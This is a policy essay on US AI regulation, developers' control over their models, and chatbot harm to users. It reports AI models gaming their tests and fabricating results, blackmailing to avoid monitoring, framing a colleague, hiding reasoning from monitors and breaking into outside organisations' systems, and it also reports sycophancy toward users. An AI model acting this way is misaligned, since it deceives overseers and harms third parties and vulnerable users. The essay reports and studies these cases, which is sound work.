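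Companies may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from the White House. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since a developer that hopes for federal contracts may treat a request as an order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, calling the administration's current approach licensing in effect. If this is right, American developers need approval before release, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing statute would normally provide.

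The Commerce Department has already imposed export controls on one model, Anthropic's Fable, because of a vulnerability. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI leaves open whether the decision was wise, but criticises the department for improvising with powers not designed for advanced AI and for giving the company no due process. Officials have had little time to enforce the laws that were written for advanced AI. By early December, California's penalties had been available for eleven months and the Commission's for four, while New York's had not yet taken effect.

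On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with leading AI companies. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. The president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told the laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

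The task force met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as participants. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up its own safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a committee of its independent board members will "aim" to review compliance by the same date. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the published commitments do not require them to release the findings. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

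The Commerce Department's testing centre, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the federal body best placed to check the companies, but it is weak. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. According to América TeVé, the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics shape the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

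### Bills in Congress

Four bills would replace some of these promises with duties. None had become law by early December.

| Bill | What it would compel | Who would check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Meeting government safety standards; testing before internal or outside use; incident reports | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency halt |
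| MONITOR Act | Approval before each release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | No approval, no release |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and annual audits | Independent verification organisations | Emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keeping a working means of shutdown; incident reports within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Order to slow down or shut down |

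Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues, who favour stronger rules, consider it the strongest of the bills. The act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight over AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. Because Maloy is a Republican, SAFE is the only one of the three broader bills whose current version has formal support from both parties. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

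Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Like medicine licensing, it would bar a company from selling a product until it is approved. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, is narrower. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, MeriTalk reports. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, which partly answers the worry that officials would delay applications.

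As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to provide transparency and incident reports. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. The bill text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor would largely measure a company against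 its own framework.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the heaviest daily fines, up to $2 million, or up to $20 million for defying an emergency order, but its coverage is narrow. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new model might not be covered until it had a year of sales. The bill also covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, two days after OpenAI disclosed it. As introduced, the bill might not have applied to that break-in, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

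A federal law could also reduce regulation by overriding state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. By December, SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER all left stronger state laws in place.

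Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a Republican president can still veto what they pass. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

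### Sandwich shops and AI companies

In 2024, critics said that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. In most American cities, a sandwich shop needs a permit before it opens, and a health inspector can arrive unannounced and close it. No American official had comparable powers over a company training an advanced model. The companies had made voluntary safety promises to the Biden administration. Governor Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in September 2024, and the European legal obligations would not apply for another year.

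Even then, the remark was an exaggeration. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A large AI company also deals with privacy and competition authorities that rarely deal with sandwich shops, so if you simply counted the rules, the shop might have had fewer. But the comparison was fair for rules that let an official check a product before the public is exposed to it.

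The remark is no longer fair to Europe, where the Commission can examine a model and order it off the market, or to China. In the United States, the largest developers must now publish safety plans and report some incidents or face a fine, which was not the case in 2024. But no American statute requires a permit to release an advanced model, and in November California's experts were still recommending that the state acquire the power to shut one down. The Commerce Department's testing centre has the same budget as in 2024, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports. Federal road safety officials, by contrast, crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. On permits and inspection, the remark is still largely true of the United States, though the White House's informal control over releases complicates the comparison.

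### Training and internal use

Most of the binding rules apply when a model reaches the public. None of the laws described here requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run. The European Act comes closest to regulating training, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and the developer may learn this during training. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

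There are also few binding rules on internal use, in which a company runs a model for its own work before or instead of selling it. China's Measures exempt it. California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send summaries to the state, but sets no level of risk at which they must stop. Much of the work that worries researchers most is therefore governed only by the companies' own policies. For example, the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and Anthropic's automated research takes place inside the company.

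On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but no law required the delay or would stop the company from shortening the next one. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts.

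Of the four bills, SAFE would regulate this work the most, because it provides for tests before internal use and limits on the pace of development. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its requirements would not apply until July 2028.

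## Do developers control what they build?

Congress would have little reason to regulate training if developers could reliably make a model behave as they intend. Developers do choose the training data, the tasks and the scoring rule, and they can withdraw a model that misbehaves. Premise 1 concerns the narrower question of whether these powers let a developer guarantee, or even predict, how a model will act in a situation its training did not cover.

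### How a score goes wrong

A developer who trains a coding agent wants programs that work for every input, break nothing else and make sense to the next engineer. No machine can check all of this in a few seconds, and training requires scoring an enormous number of attempts. So she writes automatic tests and scores the agent by whether its program passes them. The tests are a reasonable stand-in, because most programs that pass them do work. But training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score, whether or not she intended it. If the agent happens to earn the score without writing a working program, training makes it more likely to do so again. Researchers call this reward hacking.

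Suppose the agent's honest attempts pass the tests 70 per cent of the time, and in 1 attempt out of 100 it alters the tests to accept anything. Altering the tests always earns full marks but never produces a working program. Real training methods often compare several attempts at the same task and strengthen those that scored above the average. In a simplified version, each round multiplies the share of each approach by its average score, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent. The odds that the agent alters the tests then grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, in every round.

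| Round of training | Attempts that alter the tests | Score the developer sees | Programs that really work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 70% | 69% |
| 5 | 6% | 72% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% | 52% |
| 15 | 68% | 90% | 22% |
| 20 | 93% | 98% | 5% |

A developer who looks only at the score sees steady progress, while the share of working programs falls from about two in three to one in twenty. The tests left out a condition that a human employee would have taken for granted, much as the order in Wiener's bottle factory did. Nobody made a programming mistake, and the agent need not have wanted to deceive anyone.

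By the same arithmetic, if the agent never tries altering the tests, the share of attempts that cheat stays at zero, because training cannot strengthen behaviour that does not occur. If the tasks are harder and honest work passes only 20 per cent of the time, the odds of cheating grow fivefold per round, and the agent cheats in most of its attempts after three rounds. A penalty for cheating helps only if it is large enough. If cheating loses a quarter of the marks, altering the tests still earns 75 per cent, compared with an average of 70 per cent for honest work on the original tasks.

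The habit can also spread beyond the tests. During training, an agent that has learned to write working programs may score about the same as one that has learned to satisfy the scorer, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one they have. The difference appears in new situations, such as when the agent writes a report that nobody will check. Because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same set of numbers, a change that strengthens one way of acting can alter others, though experiments are needed to find out how far this happens in practice.

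### Experiments on reward hacking

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a situation very close to the worked example. They asked small, openly available language models to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining a set of numbers to reach a target. Each model could edit both its answer file and the test file. Training used the test result as the score. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and kept the result out of training, so they could count every attempt that passed the test with a wrong answer.

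When they trained eight models directly on this task, six got better at the puzzle and only two learned to cheat. They then added a step that many developers use, in which the models imitated about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before the scored training. All of these solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2 per cent had done so by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it could not find the answer. This was enough to change the outcome for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat in the direct training but now cheated in 96 per cent of its attempts in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, hardly cheated, and the researchers can only guess why.

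Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and showed them some of the test cases. Among the Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated had risen from 3 to 38 per cent. The model wrote the expected answers straight into its program, whereas on the puzzle it had overridden the test, so it had apparently learned something more general than one trick. An AI judge counted the cheating solutions, and it agreed with human judges only moderately to substantially, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

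These were small models on a toy problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on longer jobs, such as searching computer logs for the cause of a fault. Every job could be completed honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one episode, an agent was supposed to train and evaluate a statistical model. Instead, it made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file, and the automatic check accepted both.

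The models took such shortcuts in 0 to 13.9 per cent of cases. Two DeepSeek models make the most useful comparison, because they share a design and pretraining. The model whose later training consisted mainly of imitating good examples cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases, compared with 13.9 per cent for the model whose later training used only reinforcement learning. Their later training differed throughout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the gap is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

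When Thaman made the honest solutions harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, the rate of cheating rose in all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 per cent, and the worse DeepSeek model went from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. Claude's small rise could be chance on its own, but chance is a poor explanation for a rise in every model. A developer who finds no cheating on easy tasks therefore has only limited evidence that the model won't cheat on hard ones.

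Most of Thaman's models are a year old or more. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reports how newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, handled 20 hard tasks from three large open-source software projects. Nearly every model at some point looked for an existing answer instead of working one out, though they rarely did so on easy problems. There was no answer to find, and no agent got out of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which they ran. Gui argues that the models learned the shortcut in training environments where someone had left the answers accessible, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. The study is small, and its broadest category of cheating includes looking through the software installed on the machine, which an honest engineer might also do, so it may overstate how common the behaviour is.

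### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A company could tolerate an agent that sometimes cheats on coding tests if it did nothing worse. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) investigated whether cheating on code leads to misconduct in other settings. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that a correct program would fail, and gave it hints about how to cheat. They then put it in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that would monitor the model. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain a bigger role at the firm by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

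The researchers combined these results with those of an automated auditor that probed for deception and willingness to help with harm. The model's misbehaviour on this combined measure rose as it learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to. This is usually called emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave worse in ways nobody trained it to.

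A likely reason is that pretraining has already linked cheating with other misbehaviour. In human writing, people who cheat at one thing are often untrustworthy in others, so training a model to cheat may also strengthen the other traits of such a character. The experiment offers some support for this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it cheated just as thoroughly, but its misbehaviour scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

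Jose and Stastny then tried to build in that reassurance beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. This worked by every check of the model's opinions. The model spoke well of reward hacking, stuck to its view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents, with combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. This is the more worrying of the two results because the developer gets the answer she wanted when she asks the model what it believes, but that answer does not predict what the model does after further training.

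All of these results come from one model, one set of problems and an experiment designed to produce cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, ran a similar experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and found a less consistent effect. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable brought no measurable benefit. So reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but nobody can yet predict when it will, and the best-known remedy works only in some experiments.

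### A score that depended on how testers counted cheating

Reward hacking also interferes with outsiders' tests of a model. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. When METR counted attempts that broke the rules as failures, as it normally does, the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time, roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If METR counted the cheating as success, the figure rose to more than 270 hours, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

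The higher figure is weak evidence of the model's ability. The Decoder points out that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals. The lower figure is also unreliable, because any cheating METR missed was counted as a success. Ordinary buyers rarely have METR's access to a model's reasoning, so it is even harder for them to know whether a high score reflects skill.

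OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received confidential information. That is a reason to suspect that any bias in the post favors the model. OpenAI also acknowledged cases of cheating in its system card, which describes its own tests of the model, as Buntz (2026) reported on the day of the launch in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

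### Pachocki's account from inside OpenAI

Pachocki, the chief scientist of a company that sells these models, takes such findings seriously in his September essay. Of his two kinds of alignment, goal alignment has mattered more in products so far, but he considers value alignment more important in the long run. As models become more capable, people give them broader jobs in settings less like their training, and instructions cannot cover everything. The model then has to fall back on general principles, and it should follow them whether or not it detects that anyone is watching. Pachocki sees the fundamental difficulty as generalisation, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of it, and he doubts they will get one soon without help from more powerful AI.

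Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to behave well. The first is reinforcement learning against written principles, usually with another AI model as the scorer. He says this can work very well in the average case and is a core part of how companies make today's assistants. But the scorer can grade only the situations that come up in training, and the model may not apply what it learned to other situations. He gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI's agents respected the limit on manipulating people, but they took other actions that were out of bounds and contrary to the spirit of what they had learned in other settings.

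The second method relies on pretraining. Developers write training texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model toward the well-behaved part of what it has already read. Pachocki warns that when they later train the same model hard on very difficult tasks, it can learn motivated reasoning, twisting decent-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He suspects that this happened in recent security incidents with another company's model. Jose and Stastny's experiment used documents of this second kind, which failed in much the way he describes, by giving the model agreeable opinions that did not govern its later behaviour.

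No theory lets developers predict how a model will generalise, so they have to observe it, and OpenAI has mainly done this by reading the model's chain of thought. To keep that reasoning informative, OpenAI rewards its results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to produce it regardless of what it was doing. Without that pressure, it has less incentive to hide anything. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to avoid creating pressure to make the reasoning look innocent.

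According to Pachocki, OpenAI's evaluations show that the company can rely on this method less and less. Modern agents mix their reasoning with messages to people, other agents and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes private reasoning harder to separate from graded output. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much more capable without writing any reasoning down. He hopes to repair the method, for instance by combining it with direct monitoring of the network's internal activity, but he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back progress in AI.

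The essay gives no figures for this decline. Thaman's results suggest that the method had gaps even with older models. Of the cheating episodes where the reasoning was visible, 72 per cent included an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was a sensible way to save time. Someone reading the reasoning could have caught those, but the other 28 per cent contained no such statement.

Pachocki concludes from these two problems that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling, which means training with ever more computing power, at full speed for much longer. If the training methods are unreliable and the means of checking them is getting worse, each larger model is riskier than the last. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist, and he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. The strongest argument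 he sees for pressing on is that the world needs powerful, well-aligned models to defend itself against dangerous ones, but he does not think this excuses recklessness.

One scientist's judgement does not settle the matter. He does not say that today's models are beyond control, and "much longer" is vague. But he has seen evidence that outsiders have not seen, and it is awkward for a chief scientist to say that his own company cannot safely go on at its present pace.

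### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which it called a "significant security incident". Until that summer, a sceptic could reply that agents misbehaved mostly inside tests. Associated Press reports that several models were involved in the break-in, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable model it was still testing internally. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had hacked into three other organisations, also during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

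In each case the developers were testing their models, and the models went beyond the task and got into the systems of outside organisations. Those organisations were the direct victims, though the developers were also somewhat embarrassed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training afterwards.

These incidents matter for premise 1 mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ many of the people who know most about alignment, were running the tests themselves. If they did not foresee what their agents would do, a less experienced developer is unlikely to do better. But the incidents don't show how often such things happen, since that would require knowing how many comparable tests ended without trouble.

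### Artificial tests and missing safeguards

Much of the experimental evidence comes from artificial situations. Jose and Stastny gave their model impossible tests and told it how to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues let theirs edit the test, which a careful developer would prevent. Such experiments can show that a small impurity in the training data, followed by ordinary training on an imperfect score, can turn an honest model into one that cheats almost every time. But the 96 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often a commercial agent cheats.

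Other evidence is less open to this complaint. METR designed its tasks to measure ability, not to tempt models into cheating. Thaman's jobs could all be done honestly, and their weaknesses also exist in public tests. The July break-ins affected real companies. But there is still little good evidence on how often agents misbehave in everyday work, where nobody is recording every step. Gui found that some models could recognise that they were being tested and still went looking for the answer. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better or worse in the test, which makes any test's results harder to trust.

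Some incidents also have a simpler explanation. According to the Associated Press, observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Guardrails are restrictions developers place on a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Amazon similarly blamed badly set permissions, rather than its coding agent, for the outage of December 2025. These explanations suggest that better settings would prevent many accidents. Ordinary customers also face less danger, because they normally use a model with its guardrails on.

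A missing restriction explains how an agent was able to enter another company's systems, but not why it tried to, so the explanation does not show that developers control what a model tries to do. If a model stays within its task only when restrictions block the alternatives, its training has not succeeded, and safety depends on people getting every setting right. Engineers sometimes get settings wrong, and testers remove restrictions on purpose to find out what a model can do. Both people and models failed, and developers have to plan for both kinds of failure.

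### Is alignment improving?

Test results give some reason for optimism. In Thaman's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took shortcuts in 3.9 per cent of cases and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in none, at least on tasks of standard difficulty. Better-built tests helped even more. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring and checked each step, the average rate of shortcuts across all the models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models still completed almost as many tasks. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

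Khalifa and colleagues also found ways to prevent the cheating they had induced. When they removed the cheating examples before training, the Qwen model hardly cheated and solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles honestly, its best result under any condition. Penalties during training also worked, though larger ones worked better. Forbidding the model to change the tests stopped most of the cheating, but the model then solved far fewer puzzles honestly, and under the strictest wording it solved none. Developers therefore have effective tools against at least some kinds of reward hacking.

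But the best of these fixes needed a way to tell a real solution from a fake one. Checking the answer to an arithmetic puzzle takes a fraction of a second, but checking a legal opinion, a medical plan or a large piece of software can take an expert days, and the expert may still be wrong. Developers use imperfect scores because they have no perfect ones, and the shortage is worst for the difficult work they most want agents to do.

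Progress has also been uneven from model to model. GPT-5.6 Sol came out well after the two Claude models that Thaman compared, yet it set METR's record for detected cheating. Pachocki's claim about its successor is a company's description of its own product, and he adds that alignment may not improve as fast as intelligence. Even if the failure rate falls, the number of failures can rise when models are used more. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks causes 1,000 failures over a million tasks. If the next model fails half as often but performs four million tasks, it causes 2,000. The second model is more reliable, but it could do more harm in total, especially if people also trust it with more important work.

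Some researchers hope to escape this race by having AI systems do the alignment research. Pachocki sees OpenAI's planned automated researcher as part of the way forward, alongside slowing down. An automated researcher could try thousands of remedies where a human team tries a few, and it should do well on faults that people can describe and measure.

Even a perfect record on a list of known faults would not cover faults that nobody has found yet, however, and nobody had listed the break-ins of July. The automated researcher would also work toward a score, such as how rarely a fault appears in testing, and a remedy that hides the fault would score as well as one that removes it. As a remedy, Jose and Stastny's documents passed every check of the model's opinions but made its behaviour worse, and human researchers noticed only because they also measured something else. An automated researcher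 would have to look for evidence against its own success at least as readily as they did, and developers do not yet know how to train for that reliably.

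## Harm to the people who use AI

Developers score chatbots partly on whether people like their answers. People who ask about a quarrel, a symptom or a sleepless night may like an answer that doesn't help them. Premise 2 is that AI's failures already harm users. Testing it requires finding people who are worse off than they would have been without the AI, which is harder than finding AI users who are badly off.

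### How approval becomes flattery

When OpenAI rates a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, it combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI explains in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean telling people what they want to hear.

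Suppose a user writes that he is about to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while an admiring one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a quarter of the total and quality the rest, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.725 to 0.675, but if approval makes up 40 per cent, the admiring reply does, at 0.72 to 0.68. The admiring reply scores higher whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total, although nobody has told the model to flatter.

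In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

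OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. The update did well on standard tests, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction. Like the training signal, the user trial measured approval, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

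OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's user forum, quotes its first public statement, which said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing story about itself, so this is good evidence of the mechanism, but OpenAI did not offer a count of people harmed.

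### Experiments on flattery and dependence

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University compared 11 AI models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than the humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who used the flattering chatbot came away more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

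Participants were assigned to a chatbot at random, so the flattery probably caused the difference. The harm is modest, and the researchers measured only what people said they would do, without checking whether the friendship survived. More troubling, participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If people prefer the version that gives them worse advice, a company cannot rely on complaints to discover the problem.

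The evidence on dependence is weaker. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people. But the researchers let participants choose how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

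### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental-health crisis while using ChatGPT. The company had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The last column below applies the same rates to a user base 50% larger.

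| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

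The rows cannot be added together because a person who shows several signs appears in several rows. The figures are also weekly, so the number over a year is larger if different people are in crisis in different weeks.

The rates are uncertain. OpenAI warns that its detection system can find most of the real cases only if it accepts some false alarms, and when events are rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. For example, if 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, a detector that finds 80 per cent of them flags 800 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else, that adds about 700 more. The company would then report a rate of 0.15 per cent when the true rate was 0.10 per cent, and nearly half of the people flagged would not be planning suicide. OpenAI's post does not give the detector's actual error rates.

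The 2025 rates may also not hold at the end of 2026 for other reasons. OpenAI said the rates might change materially as it refined its definitions and as its users' behaviour changed. A service that grows by half also gains new kinds of users, who may be more or less troubled than the early ones. The models have changed too, and a chatbot that responds differently to the first sign of distress will have different conversations afterwards, which changes what the detector flags.

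More fundamentally, the table counts people in distress, and many of them were in distress before they opened the app. Harm depends on what the chatbot tells them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often it responds well, but even if it did so for 99 per cent of the 1.2 million people in the second row, 12,000 people a week would still get a bad answer at a dangerous moment.

In OpenAI's own tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 77 per cent of the time, and the October version 91 per cent. On conversations about delusions and mania, the score rose from 27 to 92 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental-health tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Testing a new model on cases chosen because earlier models did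 badly on them tends to exaggerate the improvement. The company adds that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers depending on the subject. They agreed on which answers were undesirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The model probably improved, but by less than the most striking scores suggest.

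### *Raine* and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and was defective by design. He died two weeks before OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The complaint concerns the earlier version, which OpenAI later restored.

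OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues Adam broke its terms of use, had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back to the age of 11, and had said that people around him ignored his requests for help. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. Even if all of this is true, the chatbot could still have made things worse, because a long-standing illness makes a person easier to harm and a hundred good replies do not undo the effect of a few terrible ones. The logs OpenAI cites are under seal, so outsiders cannot assess the whole conversation.

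A single judge in San Francisco is now handling *Raine* together with other ChatGPT product liability cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the group as it stood in June. Five of the first eight cases concerned deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls would not have protected the three adults. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

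OpenAI and the families suing it are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe damages for a defect even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI says it provides a service, in which case that rule would not apply and the families would have to prove that the company was careless. The families reply that the defect is OpenAI's choice to make the chatbot emotionally intimate.

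States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not, a charge that depends less on what caused any one death. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make people dependent on ChatGPT, much as they had argued against social media companies.

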